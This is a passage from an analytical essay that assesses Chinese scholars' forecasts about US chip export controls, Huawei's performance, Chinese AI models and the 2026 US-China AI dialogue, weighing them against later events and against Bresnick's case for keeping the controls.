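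Hoyle's main criticism, that Chinese scholars rarely engaged with American concerns, also applies to the 2022 article. Chen and Wang Lei present the sanctions purely as containment. They never mention the American criminal charges against Huawei, which include bank fraud, theft of trade secrets and dealings with Iran, although Huawei's own annual report describes them.

### Three forecasts of American policy

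Chen and Wang ended with three forecasts. They expected sanctions to become more precise, with restrictions on particular companies and executives and some relief where the rules hurt American firms. Five months later, the October 2022 controls instead covered the whole of China.

The forecast was more accurate about the effort to limit American losses. Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place Appendix* (2022) estimated that the new rules would cost four American equipment makers between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion a year, out of $16.2 billion in sales to China. Even at the high estimate, they would keep more than two-thirds of those sales. But Washington was willing to impose losses of that size on its own companies, so their lobbying can limit controls without preventing them.

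Chen and Wang also predicted that Biden would build a coalition of allies to keep advanced technology from China. This was their best forecast, as Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking equipment within a year. But they had imagined a wider coalition. They cited a proposal for a "T-12" forum of technologically advanced democracies, and expected Washington to appeal to shared values and press its allies to screen investments. For chips, the decisive partners were Japan and the Netherlands, which make machines China cannot easily replace. This much smaller arrangement fits Chen's claim that decoupling will stay partial better than the broad coalition he predicted would.

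Their last forecast was that Washington would try to bring China into a new American-led order of technology rules. It is vague, and it fits badly with the other two, since sanctions and a hostile coalition shut China out. Foreign factories do follow American export rules, but China has responded with its own controls on minerals. The two governments now negotiate over both, which looks more like bargaining between two rule-makers than an American-led order. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some members of Congress worry about Trump negotiating chip controls with Beijing at all.

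### Huawei and Chinese chipmaking in 2025 and 2026

Huawei (2026) reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025 and a net profit of 68 billion. Revenue was about 1 per cent below the 2020 record, so Chen was right that the sanctions would not finish the company. But Huawei's sales had grown by almost half in the three years to 2020, and five years later they were no higher. The company also spent 192.3 billion yuan on research in 2025, about 50 billion more than in 2020, for roughly the same revenue. Sanctions are probably not the only reason, but these results are what one would expect of a company that had to replace much of what it used to buy.

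The recovery has also slowed. Revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2024 but only 2.2 per cent in 2025, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain 'Steady'*. In the first half of 2026 revenue rose by 9.6 per cent, but net profit fell by 36 per cent to 23.8 billion yuan. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026) attributes the fall to more expensive inputs and heavier research spending.

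China's chip industry as a whole has expanded under the controls. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), it spent $12 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2019, $22.4 billion in 2022 and $35.5 billion in 2023, with the largest rise in the first full year after the October 2022 rules. Much of that money went to foreign suppliers, and some Chinese factories were probably buying early, before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect. The spending therefore shows that China was making a serious effort to become independent but was still far from it. It is also consistent with Fuller's finding that licensing was loose.

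In the first ten months of 2026, China's chip exports rose by 101.9 per cent, according to Xinhua. That figure measures value, and the input costs that hurt Huawei suggest that component prices rose a lot this year. Foreign companies such as Samsung also make memory chips in China. The increase shows that China is a major producer of chips, but not that it can make the most advanced ones, which the American controls mainly target.

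Chen and Wang's forecasts covered only American policy, but China could also end the trade that remains. The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing already restricts foreign firms' access to its market as Chinese firms become more capable. Qualcomm and Intel still earn a great deal in China, but Beijing could push them out without any new rule from Washington if Chinese companies learn to make good enough substitutes.

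## How Chen expects China to respond, and what follows for AI

Chen has advised Beijing, mostly on diplomacy and trade, and has predicted what it will do. His predictions about technology are in a 2021 article on standards and the 2025 article on AI, which is addressed mainly to Washington.

### Diplomacy and standards

In December 2020, Chen and Ge Jianhao expected a short détente while Biden dealt with the pandemic and a divided Congress. *How Should China Use a Biden Window of Opportunity?* (2020) urged Beijing to use it. They wanted Chinese diplomats to soften their aggressive "wolf warrior" style, reopen trade talks, hold regular military exchanges and stay out of ideological arguments. They also wanted Beijing to sign economic agreements with third countries to gain bargaining power in case Washington tried an economic blockade.

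The article contains no advice on technology, which comes up mainly in a forecast that Biden might later take "more precise and systematic measures" in that area. The plan to gain leverage through third countries had little success. China and the EU agreed an investment treaty in principle that same month, but the European Parliament froze it the following May, after the two sides sanctioned each other over Xinjiang.

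Minerals gave Beijing much more leverage. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that China's controls on rare earths frightened the second Trump administration into a softer technology policy. Chen and Ge did not foresee this. The 2025 article doesn't mention minerals, although Beijing had restricted rare earth exports four months before it came out.

Chen predicted that China would change the existing system of technical standards from within. These standards let equipment from different makers work together, and many in the West feared that China would rewrite them. In *Should the West Fear China's Increasing Role in Technical Standard Setting?* (2021), Li Xirui and Chen accepted that China's role was growing. Between 2011 and 2020, the number of secretariats it held rose by 73 per cent in ISO and 67 per cent in IEC, the two main standards bodies.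 But they thought Chinese exporters would keep choosing standards that foreign customers accept, partly because different Chinese ministries sometimes issue inconsistent standards. They also noted that Huawei had just published licence fees for its 5G patents, as Western patent holders do, and capped them at $2.50 a phone.

This reasoning works well for 5G, because a phone that doesn't support the world standard is nearly useless abroad. It is less convincing for AI, because a company in Kenya can use a Chinese model whether or not the model follows American practice.

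### "Divergence without divorce"

Chen wrote about AI in 2019, but his main text on the subject is an August 2025 article in which Chen and Chen argue that AI is "splintering unevenly". They think the US and China are drifting apart in frontier research and ideas about governance, but still converging where systems have to work together. In 2022, Chen expected some technologies to separate and others to stay linked, but in the 2025 article he and his co-author see both happening within AI.

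Chen and Chen call China's approach a dual-track strategy. Chinese companies keep trying to build the most advanced systems despite the limits on chips. Their example is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of the company's Ascend processors into one machine. At the same time, China promotes cheap models that many people can use, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1. Chen and Chen say that by 2024 Alibaba's cloud business had put Qwen into more than 10,000 enterprises in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

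They connect this to the Digital Silk Road, Beijing's programme of digital investment abroad, which supplies fibre-optic cables, hardware, surveillance systems and AI tools for governments. They think the United States leads in research and top-end chips, while China is gaining a place in the markets that will grow fastest. They list the surveillance systems without comment, although Western governments' worries about the programme are in large part about these systems.

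The prediction about developing countries has held up so far. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). Wyckoff (2026) reports in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China also wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

Beijing may be the main threat to the cheap-model track. ICAS (2026), a newsletter from the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, says Chinese regulators are thought to be considering limits on foreign access to China's advanced models, including those whose weights anyone can now download.

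### Checking the article's evidence

Chen and Chen give R1's reported training cost as $5 million to $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it developed into R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. That covers V3's final training run but excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000. The training was certainly cheap, but developing R1 from scratch would have cost more than $6 million. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to stay within the October 2022 limits. R1 is therefore evidence of efficient engineering on American hardware, but weak evidence of how China would manage without it.

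They also claim that CloudMatrix performs as well as Western alternatives. If anything, this understates its raw speed. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that CloudMatrix could do about 1.7 times as many calculations per second as Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72. But it used 384 processors against Nvidia's 72, and about four times the electricity, so each calculation took more than twice the power. The extra power is probably manageable for China, which is adding generating capacity quickly. Needing five times as many processors is a more serious problem, because Huawei struggles to make enough of them. SemiAnalysis also noted that Huawei still relied on foreign factories for much of the silicon and memory. Chen and Chen are right that clever design can make up for weak chips in one machine, but it does not fix a shortage of chips.

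The claim about research partners is harder to check because the article doesn't name the study it relies on. Chen and Chen say that American AI research has the most impact when done with Chinese partners, while China does better with India, South Korea, Australia and several others than with the United States. They conclude that less collaboration would hurt the United States more than China. Studies of this kind usually measure impact by counting citations, which is a poor guide to what a country would lose. Strong researchers are more likely to have foreign co-authors, and leading AI companies keep much of their best work secret. A 2024 analysis of five million AI papers by AlShebli and colleagues compared similar papers and found that the two countries had more impact together than either had without the other. This supports the case for collaboration but not the claim that the United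 States needs it more.

In the article, Chen and Chen wrongly warn that Washington is limiting access to TensorFlow and PyTorch, the American toolkits that most developers use to build AI models. Both are open source, and American export rules generally do not apply to published software. Anyone in China can download them.

Two later events fit Chen and Chen's prediction of "parallel AI stacks with shrinking bridges" much better than anything about PyTorch. In June 2026, Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 18 days on security grounds, without consulting allies, according to ICAS. Alibaba, meanwhile, told its staff to replace Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, with Alibaba's own.

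Their figure for Nvidia's losses, up to $400 million a quarter, understates their case. Nvidia gave that number in August 2022, for one quarter. In May 2025, it expected new limits to cost it about $8 billion in a single quarter.

### The case for keeping the controls

Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that losses on that scale may still be worth bearing if the controls protect a military advantage. Bresnick starts from facts that Chen and Chen would mostly accept and also describes a Chinese dual-track approach. In Bresnick's version, Chinese companies use the best American chips they can get while the state pays for the development of domestic ones.

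This leads to the opposite advice. Beijing decided more than a decade ago that dependence on foreign chips was a weakness, and it knows Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Bresnick therefore expects it to keep subsidising Chinese chips whether the controls are strict or loose. Strict controls would add little to that effort, but they would deprive Chinese AI companies of computing power they can't yet replace. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Bresnick estimates that these will provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce.

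Chen and Chen hold that controls speed up substitution. Washington relaxed its controls on some chips in December 2025, which offers a rough test of this claim. If the controls were driving substitution, it should then have slowed. Instead, Bresnick reports, Beijing told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and by June it still had not approved imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had released for sale.

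This is good evidence for Bresnick's view of what controls do now, but weaker evidence about what they did earlier. Chinese officials who had watched ZTE and Huawei lose their suppliers had good reason to distrust a relaxation that Washington could reverse. The early controls may well have sped up substitution, as Chen and Chen say, even if lifting them would not slow it down again. If so, some of the harm Chen and Chen warn about has already happened, and the United States cannot undo it by selling more chips.

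Bresnick's military argument relies on the same Georgetown centre's study of thousands of People's Liberation Army (PLA) procurement documents. The PLA asked for drone swarms, unmanned vehicles and systems that help commanders make decisions. American chips can help because the PLA buys some through distributors and adopts commercial Chinese models trained on them. DeepSeek's name appears repeatedly in the documents. Bresnick admits that many image-recognition tasks don't need advanced chips and that smuggling is widespread, so he recommends controls only as a way to gain time.

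Chen and Chen partly answer this in their 2025 article. They accept that the United States should protect military AI and classified data, so they would presumably not object to a ban on selling chips to the PLA. But such a ban would not stop the PLA from using a civilian model that a company had trained on legally bought chips. The only reply their text supports is that Chinese engineers will make up for the missing chips. CloudMatrix shows that they can do this in a single machine, but Huawei's production figures suggest that they can't yet do it on the scale of a national industry.

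### Chip licences since the article

The article opens with the deal of August 2025 under which Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chips sold to China. Chen and Chen complain that this put revenue ahead of reducing risk. That is fair, since a fee paid by the seller doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. But they also write that the deal slowed China's access to advanced chips, which gets the sequence backwards. According to *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026), an Al Jazeera explainer, the White House curbed sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and agreed three months later to allow them. The deal attached a fee to sales that the government had previously blocked.

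Washington went further that December, when Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent share of the revenue. It loosened the licensing rules for such chips in January 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers become "addicted" to American technology. Beijing understood this aim, which helps explain why it held back approval. Chen and Chen blame decoupling on Washington alone, but in this case Beijing hesitated to buy chips that Washington had offered to sell.

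The rules of November 2026 target another route, the use of American chips in data centres outside China. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train models this way, which the earlier rules did not clearly prevent. Under the new rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a leading training cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials think that chips sold there may end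 up in China.

The same document repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and Trump's officials never enforced. Washington has therefore dropped most of that system and tightened a narrower one aimed at China and a few likely transit countries. In form, this is close to the "selective safeguards" that Chen and Chen recommend, but they also asked for multilateral cooperation, and Washington made these rules alone. China's foreign ministry called the rules "economic coercion".

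### How far Chinese models are behind

The gap between Chinese and American models is small so far, though Chinese models should be falling behind if the controls work as Bresnick hopes. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, ranked fifth among about 500 models in independent tests, ahead of Google's, according to ICAS. American companies have released stronger models since then, but in late 2026 the best Chinese models are only months behind the best public American ones.

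The small gap is the best evidence for the dual-track strategy, but efficient engineering is only one explanation for the gap. Others are renting American chips abroad and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation effort yet against its models. ICAS points out that distillation is legal and that American companies use it too, although distilling a model without permission breaks the terms of service. A Chinese company that relies on distillation needs an American model to copy, so it would struggle to take the lead.

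There is also some evidence of real independence. Bresnick acknowledges that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has trained a model on Chinese-made chips. Nobody has shown how much each of these factors contributes. The November rules should help separate them. If the gap widens once Chinese companies lose their rented chips, that would suggest the chips mattered more than Chen and Chen allow.

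### Red lines and the AI dialogue

Chen and Chen propose "managed interdependence", which would keep most technology links under agreed rules. Each side would set red lines around its most sensitive areas, and multilateral enforcement would replace unilateral restrictions. Research cooperation would continue wherever both sides benefit, especially on the risks of very advanced AI.

The article doesn't explain how anyone would verify the red lines. It suggests transparent supply chains, third-party auditing and international standards, but doesn't specify who the auditors would be, what they could inspect or what would happen after a violation. It names military AI and classified datasets as American red lines and gives no Chinese ones. Both are among the hardest subjects for outsiders to audit, since no army will show a foreign inspector its targeting software. Chips are easier to check because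 they are physical objects that inspectors can count, but the article proposes no chip limit that they could enforce.

The two governments have since set up something much more modest. In September 2026 they agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that the White House text says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text says AI. Li and Qi (2026), in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, report that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue as part of the trade talks and have held a first session. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*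 (2026).

As Chen and Chen predicted, the two countries have kept talking about shared dangers while competing. The dialogue includes none of the enforcement they asked for, which some specialists think is sensible. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want officials and engineers to exchange technical advice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without negotiating anything like an arms control treaty. They would also keep export controls off the agenda. Their plan has a better chance of surviving the chip dispute than one that first requires agreement on red lines, but it would leave in place the export controls that are Chen and Chen's main complaint.

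Even the incident channel is vague. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either government should do after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The firmest checks so far are American. The Associated Press reports that the November rules require overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users.
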